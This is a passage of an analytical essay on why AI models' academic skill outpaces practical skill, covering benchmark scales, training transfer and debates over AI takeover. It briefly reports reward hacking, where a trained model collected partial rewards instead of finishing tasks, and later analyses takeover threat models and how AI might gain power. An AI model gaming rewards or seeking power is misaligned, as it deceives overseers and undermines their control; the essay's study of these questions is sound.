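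Eleven of the 14 models in *PACE* also had at least one relative from the same company in the sample. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, their formula could still learn from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. If all of a company's models share an unusual strength at agent work, as Claudiness suggests, a formula can learn this from the relatives and apply it to the model left out. Guo and colleagues' formula could not do this, so theirs was the harder test and is probably the better guide to how a model from a new company would perform. Song and colleagues warn that their own method may fail for a model of a new type.

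The jobs also differ. Three of the four benchmarks in *PACE* are about software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. At the bank, the agent has to help a customer while obeying rules that may forbid what the customer wants. Balancing these aims is closer to practical ability in the full sense, and Claudius had a lot of trouble with this kind of conflict.

It isn't clear how much each of these matters. To find out, someone could apply Song and colleagues' method to the bank tasks, choosing the best 100 questions while leaving out one company at a time. If the predictions were still good, the problem would be with ordinary exams. If they were bad, dealing with customers would seem more like a separate skill that test questions can't measure. But fifteen models and one simulated bank would be weak evidence either way.

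### Adding people to the scale

All of these studies compare models with each other, so they can't show how far models are above or below people. A September 2026 version of Epoch's index adds human test-takers, which reveals a problem with using a single scale.

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a person or model with higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. But average people get nearly full marks on some visual puzzles and do no better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. The formula can't account for both results if it gives each person or model a single capability number.

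The new index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *σ*(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*),

where the *θ*s are the abilities, the *a*s are the weights, *d* is the difficulty and *g* is the score one would get by guessing. Nobody decides in advance what the four abilities are. They come out of the data, and then people name them after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

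| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, visual physics | Above the average person, below experts |
| Science knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group, including panels of experts |
| Agent tasks | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has tested recent models |

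In the table, the best models are ahead of panels of experts on science questions but only about as good as a skilled generalist at agent tasks. This level gap is compatible with the high correlations above, because a gap that every model shares doesn't change their order. Matching a skilled generalist also isn't enough to do well on the Remote Labor Index. Most skilled generalists couldn't produce a professional animation or an architect's drawings, so a model can match them and still have clients reject most of its work.

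The science result probably overstates what models can do. On this scale, every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's poor score on GPQA Diamond in 2023. The benchmarks used to measure this ability also reward a breadth of knowledge that no single expert has. On one set of chemistry questions, the experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

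The formula also adds the abilities together, so a great strength can make up for a weakness. That is reasonable for many exams, but at the bank no amount of knowledge would have made up for blocking a card without permission. A version of the index that allowed a benchmark to require all of its abilities at once did not converge.

A bigger worry is that only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so many gaps, very different sets of abilities fit the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers. The runs agreed on the same four abilities only after two assumptions were added. The first is that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and a panel is at least as good as its members. The second is that each new model in a series is probably better than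 the last.

Both assumptions are sensible, though the second builds some shared progress into the results. Even with them, the runs produced different estimates of human ability. In six of the ten, the best models were level with a skilled generalist at agent tasks and were projected to pass a panel of experts by the middle of 2027. The other four placed the human groups much lower on agent tasks, so models were already close to passing all of them, but the same four put the best models below the average person at abstract puzzles.

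The two sets of runs fit the existing scores equally well. They differ mainly in their estimates of how people perform on agent tasks, for which there are only a handful of human scores. Having more people attempt those tasks would therefore help more in deciding between the two than testing more models.

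## Why academic and practical skill develop at different speeds

Language models could pass professional exams by 2023, but in 2025 one still lost money selling from an office fridge. Researchers and journalists have proposed several explanations for the delay. All of them may be partly right, but they differ in which skills they imply will lag and what would help those skills improve.

### Automatic scoring

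In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly graded behavior more likely. In school mathematics, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the correct one. Proofs are harder to mark, but Lee (2026) explains in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that writing them in Lean effectively turns mathematical reasoning into programming, so a computer can check them too. Nobody knows how to write a program that grades attempts to calm an angry client, and paying people to judge every attempt would be slow and expensive.

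Scoring also teaches most on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Many current methods have the model attempt each task several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the others. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. When the chance of success is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is over 99% if a model's success rate is 50%, but only about 8% if its success rate is 1%. Success rates on long practical tasks often start near 1%, because one early mistake can spoil the rest of the attempt.

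In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they trained an open-weight model on office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. The model had four attempts at each task, and it fully completed only 17% of the tasks at least once. With partial credit and a small reward for effort, it earned some reward on 83% of them. But partial credit is easy to exploit. An earlier version of the scoring rewarded separate stretches of a run, and the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

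Developers call this reward hacking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments (simulated settings with tasks and a scorer) for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, and reward hacking was a top concern. They also report that environments for mathematics and coding came before those for office routines such as filing reports. Models have become good at these tasks in roughly the same order, as one would expect if automatic scoring were the main cause.

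The fact that coding came first doesn't prove this explanation, since companies may also have started there because customers would pay for it. Clock reading fits the explanation poorly. A program could draw a million clock faces and record the correct time for each, yet the best models still often misread clocks, so easy scoring evidently doesn't help if developers don't use it.

Automatic scoring is also spreading to tasks that once needed a human judge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai used agents to build environments and grade the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader also accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. This safeguard is sensible, but it requires someone to know what a correct solution looks like, and people may not agree on one when the request is vague.

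### Know-how that text leaves out

A language model learns first from text, so it should be weakest at things people seldom write down. Tacit knowledge fits that description exactly. Mitchell makes a broader argument, that people learn by seeking out information and intervening in the world, while a model learning to predict the next word does neither. (Training by reward partly answers her, because it lets a model act and see what happens.)

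The training data that AI companies buy provides some indirect evidence. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor, which sells training data to the leading labs, describes a shift from low-skilled crowdsourcing to recruiting lawyers, doctors and bankers to build training tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest in promoting this account, but labs would have little reason to pay bankers if the internet already contained everything bankers know.

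If this explanation is right, a model's skill at a task depends on how much people have written about it, rather than on whether the task is academic or practical. Novels and advice columns discuss feelings at length, so models should do well on written questions about emotions, and they do. Few people write down which program an engineer would open for a given job, which would explain why agents relied so much on their own scripts in Agents' Last Exam.

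Missing tacit knowledge is a poor explanation for some of the best-known failures. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, nearly agreed to an onion contract that a published law forbids. It lacked the habit of checking for a rule that nobody had mentioned. This habit may be tacit too, since an experienced shopkeeper checks such things without recording that she did. But if every failure to use written knowledge counts as missing tacit knowledge, it's hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

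### Practice that differs from the job

Lee borrows an idea from robotics called the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the real thing. The startup Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, with what it described as years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the hammer shifts in the robot's hand, while the floor stays still whatever the robot does. If the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that fails in reality.

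In Lee's view, mathematics and programming are like walking. A programming language has exact rules, so practice on a training problem is almost the same as real work. Law and sales are more like hammering, because they involve other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Unlike many people, Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

This is easy to confuse with the problem of scoring, but a task can have either problem without the other:

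| | Easy to simulate | Hard to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to score** | Proving a theorem | Selling a product |
| **Hard to score** | Choosing the main finding of a report | Calming an angry client |

A salesperson's results are simple to measure, but a simulated customer may not behave like a real one. Choosing a report's main finding, however, requires only the report and good judgement, not simulated people. The models in Epoch AI's trial did this badly, and Lee's explanation can't account for their poor results.

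Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made a profit selling to the simulated customers of Vending-Bench, while Claudius, a shopkeeping agent that ran on a newer model, lost money selling to real ones. The comparison isn't clean because the two shops differed in other ways, but a model that had practised only on the simulated customers would have had no experience of customers talking it into anything.

The persuasion experiments are the best evidence against a strong version of Lee's view. Models were better than professional canvassers at changing real people's minds, even though those people were as hard to simulate as anyone else. The models had presumably learned a lot about persuasion from text. Developers may therefore need realistic simulations mainly for situations that text describes badly, or where the other person keeps adapting to the model.

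### Memory and learning on the job

A company can hire someone who knows little about its business and expect her to learn it on the job. A language model's weights, however, normally stay fixed once it is in use, so anything it learns on the job has to fit in its context window or in notes it can look up later.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this difference with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He points out that people know far less than a model does and rely on continual learning instead. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anybody scoring each attempt, because she can feel how well she is doing.

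A sense of how well a task is going before it ends is called a value function. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that she has made a mistake. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the training program then applies that one score to every step, good or bad. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training more efficient. It might also make models less likely to prefer their own work to better work by people, a fault Epoch AI found in its trial.

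If models' poor learning on the job is an important cause of the gap, they should compare best with people on the first day and fall behind as the people gain experience. METR's results fit this prediction, since models compare much better with contractors who are new to a problem than with a company's own experts. The direct evidence is thin, though, and is mainly Epoch AI's finding that models hardly improved with practice at one board game.

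Longer memory alone may not fix this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That is roughly 750,000 words, enough for a long record of a person's work. But a model can have the relevant text and still not use it. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug and getting a second bug, then complaining about the second and getting the first one back, though the whole exchange was presumably still in the model's input.

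Training can improve how a model uses its memory within a task. After Mehta and colleagues trained their model, the share of information it looked up more than once while fixing software fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. This suggests that some apparent forgetfulness is just bad working habits, though it doesn't show that the model would be better at the job after six months.

### One ability or many

All of these causes assume that training in one skill improves others only to a limited extent. If skills transferred fully, training a model on mathematics would also make it good at running a shop. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the single large factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks, so anything that raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent"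 world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, because a developer that pays for more mathematics and more office work will raise both scores. To tell the worlds apart, one has to train a model on skill A and see how much skill B improves, compared with training on B directly:

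transfer = (gain in B from training on A) / (gain in B from training on B).

In a purely deep world, transfer would be 100%. In a purely contingent world it would be zero, which is what separate development means.

AI companies seem to be spending as if transfer were limited. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and reports gains in every one. Both examples fit the contingent reading, but a company might also want varied tasks because variety improves the underlying ability. Epoch AI expects that, if the contingent reading is right, models will keep improving quite generally, but only as long as developers can afford each improvement.

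### Training one skill and testing another

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to the experiment that psychologists can't do on children. The researchers trained two copies of a small model with 4 billion adjustable values. One copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. The other trained on 5,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. A reward model, which is a second AI trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored that copy's replies and was never given a correct answer.

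Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, instead trained small agents in one of five environments, such as an online shop or a crafting game, and then tested them in the other four. Here is the transfer in both studies, calculated from their scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | MATH500, competition problems | 93% |
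| Open-ended requests | AIME, harder competition problems | 61% |
| Mathematics | Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 71% |
| Mathematics | AlpacaEval, open-ended requests | 45% |
| One agent environment | The other four environments | 7–8% |

The first four rows show that academic and practical skill do not develop entirely separately, at least in this model. Training on requests with no checkable answer improved results on ordinary competition problems almost as much as training on mathematics did. This is surprising if models become good at mathematics through automatic scoring against known answers. Such scoring helped more on the hardest problems, but even there, most of the gain came without it.

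Yin and colleagues found that the copy of a raw model trained on open-ended requests made reasoning errors on 20.0% of MATH500 problems, down from 26.6%. Better formatting could explain little of the improvement, because badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. Training on 1,000 requests was enough for most of the improvement in mathematics, while replies to open-ended requests kept getting better with more. Perhaps the training mostly brought out mathematical ability that the model already had, which would explain why further requests added little.

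Open-ended requests also test only part of practical ability. The model writes one reply and another language model judges it, so neither has to gather information or deal with consequences.

The last row is much closer to the contingent world. The agents gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment they had trained in, but their average change in the other environments ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. After one agent was trained to move around a simple grid, its score for online shopping fell from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences between environments in background knowledge and in what the agent sees and can do. An agent that has learned the commands for one environment has to learn new ones for the next.

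Results for narrow environments may be a poor guide to training on a wide mixture, and Xi and colleagues got a better overall balance when they combined environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer more of what they learn from environments that give them rich information and require complex planning.

### What the Claude and Kimi cases show

Developers rarely publish experiments on their strongest models, so outsiders have to study the finished models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, for most generations, Claude models had been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general level. The software advantage remained in May 2026, but the mathematics gap may have been closing. The mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, closer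 than those of earlier models.

This is evidence against a purely deep world, in which Anthropic couldn't have made Claude unusually good at software without doing the same for mathematics. The gap might have narrowed because years of software training improved Claude's mathematics, or because Anthropic started training for mathematics directly, and nobody can tell which without knowing how it trained the models. The case isn't evidence about practical ability, because a computer can check both mathematics and code, and Epoch's scale compares Claude with other models rather than with people.

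Moonshot's case is closer to an experiment. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking and traced this to security material in its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot removed this material from both stages before the open release but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

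The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code the attacker chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

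Most of the gain in hacking came from training on other things. The score rose by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, or 83% as much. That percentage slightly overstates the share, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, and leaving out the security material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Measured in log-odds, which allow for this, the share is 73%.

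That is good evidence that two closely related skills did not develop separately. It doesn't show how a model would hack if it had never learned about security, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Nor does it show that academic training improves practical ability, because the hacking tasks come with the source code, a hint and a clear test of success. They are fully stated problems with checkable answers, which makes them more like a mathematics exam than like running a shop.

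By contrast, the older K3 suggests that ability doesn't carry over broadly from one kind of task to another. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them at hacking and mathematics. In tests by American and British government institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. If ability did carry over broadly, a model near the front on most tests should have been near the front on those as well.

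K3 may have looked stronger than it was because companies train for popular benchmarks. Sutskever suspects that teams choosing new training environments take inspiration from the tests they want a model to look good on. A model could then match its rivals on well-known tests but not on much else.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever's explanation is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Patel agreed. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

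One possible reason people learn from fewer examples than models do is that evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but argues that mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people still learn these skills from few examples, he argues, they must have a better way of learning.

Mehta and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence on the other side. Their 363 training tasks included no software engineering, yet the model improved on two tests of it, along with every other outside test they reported:

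| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar office tasks, kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, general work with software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4, using software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, fixing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, work in a terminal | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 of its 731 tasks. After training, the model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, although the scoring had never explicitly rewarded testing. It also added about 112 lines of code per task, down from 416. Checking one's work and avoiding needless changes are useful in any job, and the model seems to have carried these habits from spreadsheets to software.

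The results warrant caution because Mehta and colleagues ran the training only once and work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Before the reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. If Kimi learned the habit of testing from programming, some of the improvement on software tasks may have come from Kimi's software training.

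The results also don't directly contradict Sutskever, because he was comparing models with people. Those 3,000 runs came to about 250 million tokens, as much text as well over a thousand novels, and a new office worker needs far less instruction than that. Models clearly do generalise, but they seem to need far more examples than people do.

Training on broad, practical tasks may also improve mathematics and coding more than the reverse. Training on office tasks made Mehta and colleagues' model better at software tasks. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a much larger model, found that reinforcement learning limited to coding and search didn't improve the model's scores on three tests of general tool use, while training on a wide range of artificial agent tasks improved them substantially. Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern, in which training on open-ended requests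 helped with mathematics more than training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests. These studies used different models and tests, and a broad collection of tasks may contain some of the narrow skill. But if the pattern is real, developers began with the kind of training that carries over least, because mathematics and code were easiest to score. Practical ability would then have lagged even if the two kinds of skill overlap a great deal.

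## What the uneven profile means for arguments about AI takeover

By late November 2026 a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work had met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Takeover sceptics who argue that nerds don't run the world previously had only human examples. They can now also cite a machine that has outdone the best mathematicians at their own work and doesn't run the world.

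### The critics' inference

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The best language models have superhuman book smarts.
2. They hold very little power.
3. Therefore, superhuman book smarts do not bring power.
4. A superintelligent AI would have more of the same ability.
5. Therefore, a superintelligent AI would not gain power either.

Models are superhuman at mathematics but not at reading clocks, and few people would say that they hold much power. This shows only that book smarts aren't enough by themselves. They could still add a great deal to the power of a model that also had practical intelligence.

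Models may also lack power for reasons that have little to do with ability. Developers train them to follow instructions, and the models spend nearly all their time on tasks people give them, so their lack of power doesn't show that they would fail if they tried to gain it.

Language models' book smarts have so far brought power to the people who control the models. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales counts money as power because it helps with a wide range of goals, and AI companies earn a lot of it by selling what their models can do. The two sides of the takeover debate disagree about whether the people who now hold this power will keep it.

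The weakest step is the claim that a superintelligent AI would just have more of the ability today's models have. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are describing a machine with general competence, which today's models lack, so evidence about today's models can't refute a claim about what such a machine would do.

The uneven profile does count against a different idea, that academic and practical ability would arrive in AI as a package. Suppose that in 2022 Maria thought it equally likely that they would arrive together or separately. She gave a profile as lopsided as that of 2026 a 10% chance if they arrived together and a 60% chance if they arrived separately. After seeing the profile, she should put the probability of "together" at

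(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%.

Maria's opinion of what an AI with both kinds of ability could do should hardly change, because she still hasn't seen one. Bostrom should also change his view less than Maria, since he had allowed for an early AI that was good at technical work and bad at politics. If he gave the lopsided profile a 40% chance under "together", he would end up at 40%.

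### Capability and power

The critics have a stronger case if it doesn't depend on how book-smart models are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates capability, or what a system can do, from power, or its ability to change the world around it. According to a summary by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

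On this view, an AI's power depends largely on what people let it do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a model that invents a perfect drug still needs a factory to make the drug and a regulator to approve it.

Radiology is their most striking example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In slides for a World Bank talk, included in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. The reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

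Programs that read scans have to wait for hospitals to adopt them, which is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically turn into influence. But takeover arguments are about AI that acts without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can control even an AI with bad aims, and they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their case against a takeover therefore depends much more on security than on how clever the AI is.

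Human power also depends on other people's consent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel had been defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, but he realised that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Skill with abstract concepts may be even less correlated with extreme power than height is.

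If general competence just means success at getting what one wants, then a competent enough AI would gain power by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from the takeover argument. Its defenders can avoid this problem by comparing what different minds achieve from the same starting position. In a country where nobody had heard of him, Trump would lose his authority but keep his talent for holding a crowd, and general competence is the part he would keep. The takeover argument then rests on a substantive claim, that enough general competence can make up for starting without authority, though nobody knows how much would be enough.

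Patel's own conclusion isn't very reassuring, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outwitting humanity. He draws an analogy to the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

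A reader replied to him that thousands of nearly identical copies of a model could pursue a shared goal without the social skills that human leaders need. That may be right, but copies don't automatically work well together. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, teams of nine copies of Claude missed more of the patients who needed treatment than a single copy did.

### Do returns to intelligence diminish?

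Some critics think that extra intelligence adds little beyond the level of the smartest people. The blogger Curtis Yarvin argues in *The diminishing returns of intelligence* that intelligence is a way of finding patterns, and that there are few left to find above the level of a very smart human.

This guess was once reasonable, but it was wrong in mathematics, where AI has since found proofs that the best mathematicians had missed for generations. Yarvin also doubted that a superhuman mind would be much better at finding flaws in computer systems. One of his readers replied that Log4Shell, a serious flaw in open-source software on millions of machines, went unnoticed for years.

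Yarvin's other argument, that intelligence can't replace a missing measurement, has held up better. He borrows a puzzle from the physicist Richard Feynman about guessing the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which none of the people guessing have seen. A very intelligent AI could study portraits of the emperor's relatives and guess better than any human, but the emperor's doctor would get a more accurate answer with calipers. A mathematician can write a proof without gathering new information, but someone planning a coup has to find out which generals are loyal.

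Missing measurements also slow research down. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that better thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments, and suppose an AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If half the time on a medical project goes to trials, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast makes the project only about twice as fast. If only 1% of a mathematics project is waiting, the same AI makes it about 50 times as fast.

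Narayanan makes a similar distinction in his slides. People are limited at chess by how much they can calculate and at medical research by how much they know, while writing can only get so much better. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. Research mathematics has since turned out to be more like chess than most people expected, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing where else people are near the limit of what's possible. Even a modest advantage can also be decisive. A company that developed drugs twice as fast as its rivals would probably put some of them out of business.

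Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, objected that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on people to forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because people owe their abilities to their tools, which include AI. Better AI would therefore make people better at these tasks too.

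But people don't benefit from a tool in the same way once they can't follow its work. Levent Alpöge could rely on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although some of the mathematics was beyond him, because a computer had checked every step. A general has no such checker for a battle plan he can't follow, so he must either trust the AI or do without the part of the plan that makes it better than his own.

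The persuasion part of the prediction has only been tested at low stakes so far. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give more to charity than professional canvassers did, but the most anyone could lose was a £1 bonus.

Other people also disrupt clever plans. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for the obstacles that plans meet in practice. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine largely in secret, and everyone from informants to senior officers told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in takeover stories only the humans run into friction. He imagines hucksters cheating a machine that is trying to cheat people. In 2025, customers talked Anthropic's AI shopkeeper into giving them discounts.

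Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. Friction ruins many coups, but others succeed, and their leaders have to rely on unreliable people too.

### Can any profile refute the defenders?

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reply to people who point to a skill AIs are weak at. They write that nobody needs to say exactly how intelligent an AI is, only to see that AIs are getting better at "an ever-wider range of skills" and will eventually surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance".

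An AI's profile at a single date can't refute a claim about what AI will "eventually" do. If AI had proved every famous conjecture by 2035 but still couldn't run a shop, a defender of the claim could say that shopkeeping will come later, and could say the same in 2045. The phrase "immense practical importance" causes a similar problem, because a defender could wait to see which skills AI masters and then call those the important ones.

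The claim about an ever-wider range of skills is different because it describes the present and could have turned out false. Models might have kept improving at exams while agents remained as ineffective as AutoGPT. Instead, METR's time horizons and the best scores on the Remote Labor Index both rose sharply, which supports the part of the defenders' reply that evidence can test.

They could make the rest testable by naming the skills and a date in advance. For example, they could predict that agents will pass half of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028. If the best score were still near its 2026 level of 16% by then, despite heavy spending by developers on office work, that would be real evidence that practical ability had stalled.

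*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of that risk, in which AI outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would involve. By late 2026, language models had reached or passed the best humans at parts of research and at persuading strangers in short text chats. There is much less evidence about their skill at strategy.

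The sceptics have made some of their views hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model like GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their theory, because the theory is about how slowly society adopts AI. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said pretty much like 2025. They offered no scenario for 2035 or 2045 because, they said, such forecasts make sense only to people who already accept the other side's view.

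But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them. That is well short of AI that improves itself without help, but outsiders can track the completion rate from year to year.

Someone can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about today's models and still reject their forecast. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, grants that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that reliability lags behind capability, but still predicts that AI will change human life more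 than any earlier technology.

### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think both sides were wrong to expect AI to have the same balance of strengths and weaknesses as humans. Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's chatbots "savant systems". She uses "savant" more broadly than *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* does. These chatbots can handle many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, and they combine extreme abilities with deficits that ordinary adults don't have, such as making up facts.

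Schneider argues that AI may never pass through "strict AGI", her term for matching a normal human across the board, though many writers assume it will do so before becoming superintelligent. A chatbot can already draw on much of the internet in seconds, so a developer who fixed all its weaknesses would have something well beyond a normal human. To get a human-like machine, the developer would have to make it worse at what it does best, and nobody has a reason to do that. People who wait for a balanced, human-like AI as a warning sign could therefore miss the approach of a dangerous one.

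In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us. They expect AI to be "strange", even more so than an octopus, which is stranger than a dog. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they deny that there is any correct way to weigh the goals and environments against each other. One formula might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number.

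They also argue that silly mistakes don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack it. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gets it wrong. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, whereas critics had taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing.

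Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a bizarre failure at one or a few similar tasks nor a high score on one kind of test shows whether an AI has general ability. This seems right about the car-wash question and the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't cover the whole uneven profile. Models have also done badly at using specialised software, choosing the main finding of a report and standing up to a customer. Because these tasks are so different, the failures look more like a broad weakness than an isolated gap.

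Their theory also leaves open how dangerous AI takeover is. There may be no fact about whether Claude is smarter than a human overall, just as there may be none about whether a gymnast is fitter than a marathon runner. Even so, one of the two athletes could be better at a particular race. Gaining power is also a particular goal, and some skills help with it much more than others.

They make one testable prediction, that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as the two work differently inside. They give reading everyday scenes and manual dexterity as examples of what AI struggles with. A machine could be dangerous without either skill if people or other machines did that work for it. Schneider thinks that separate AI services may link up into larger systems that no one company designed or controls. In such a system, one program's strengths might make up for another's weaknesses.

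### When one weak skill matters

How much a weakness matters depends on how skills combine. A hypothetical AI might score 0.95 for academic skill, 0.5 for agent skill and 0.4 for social skill, where 1 is all the skill a plan could require.

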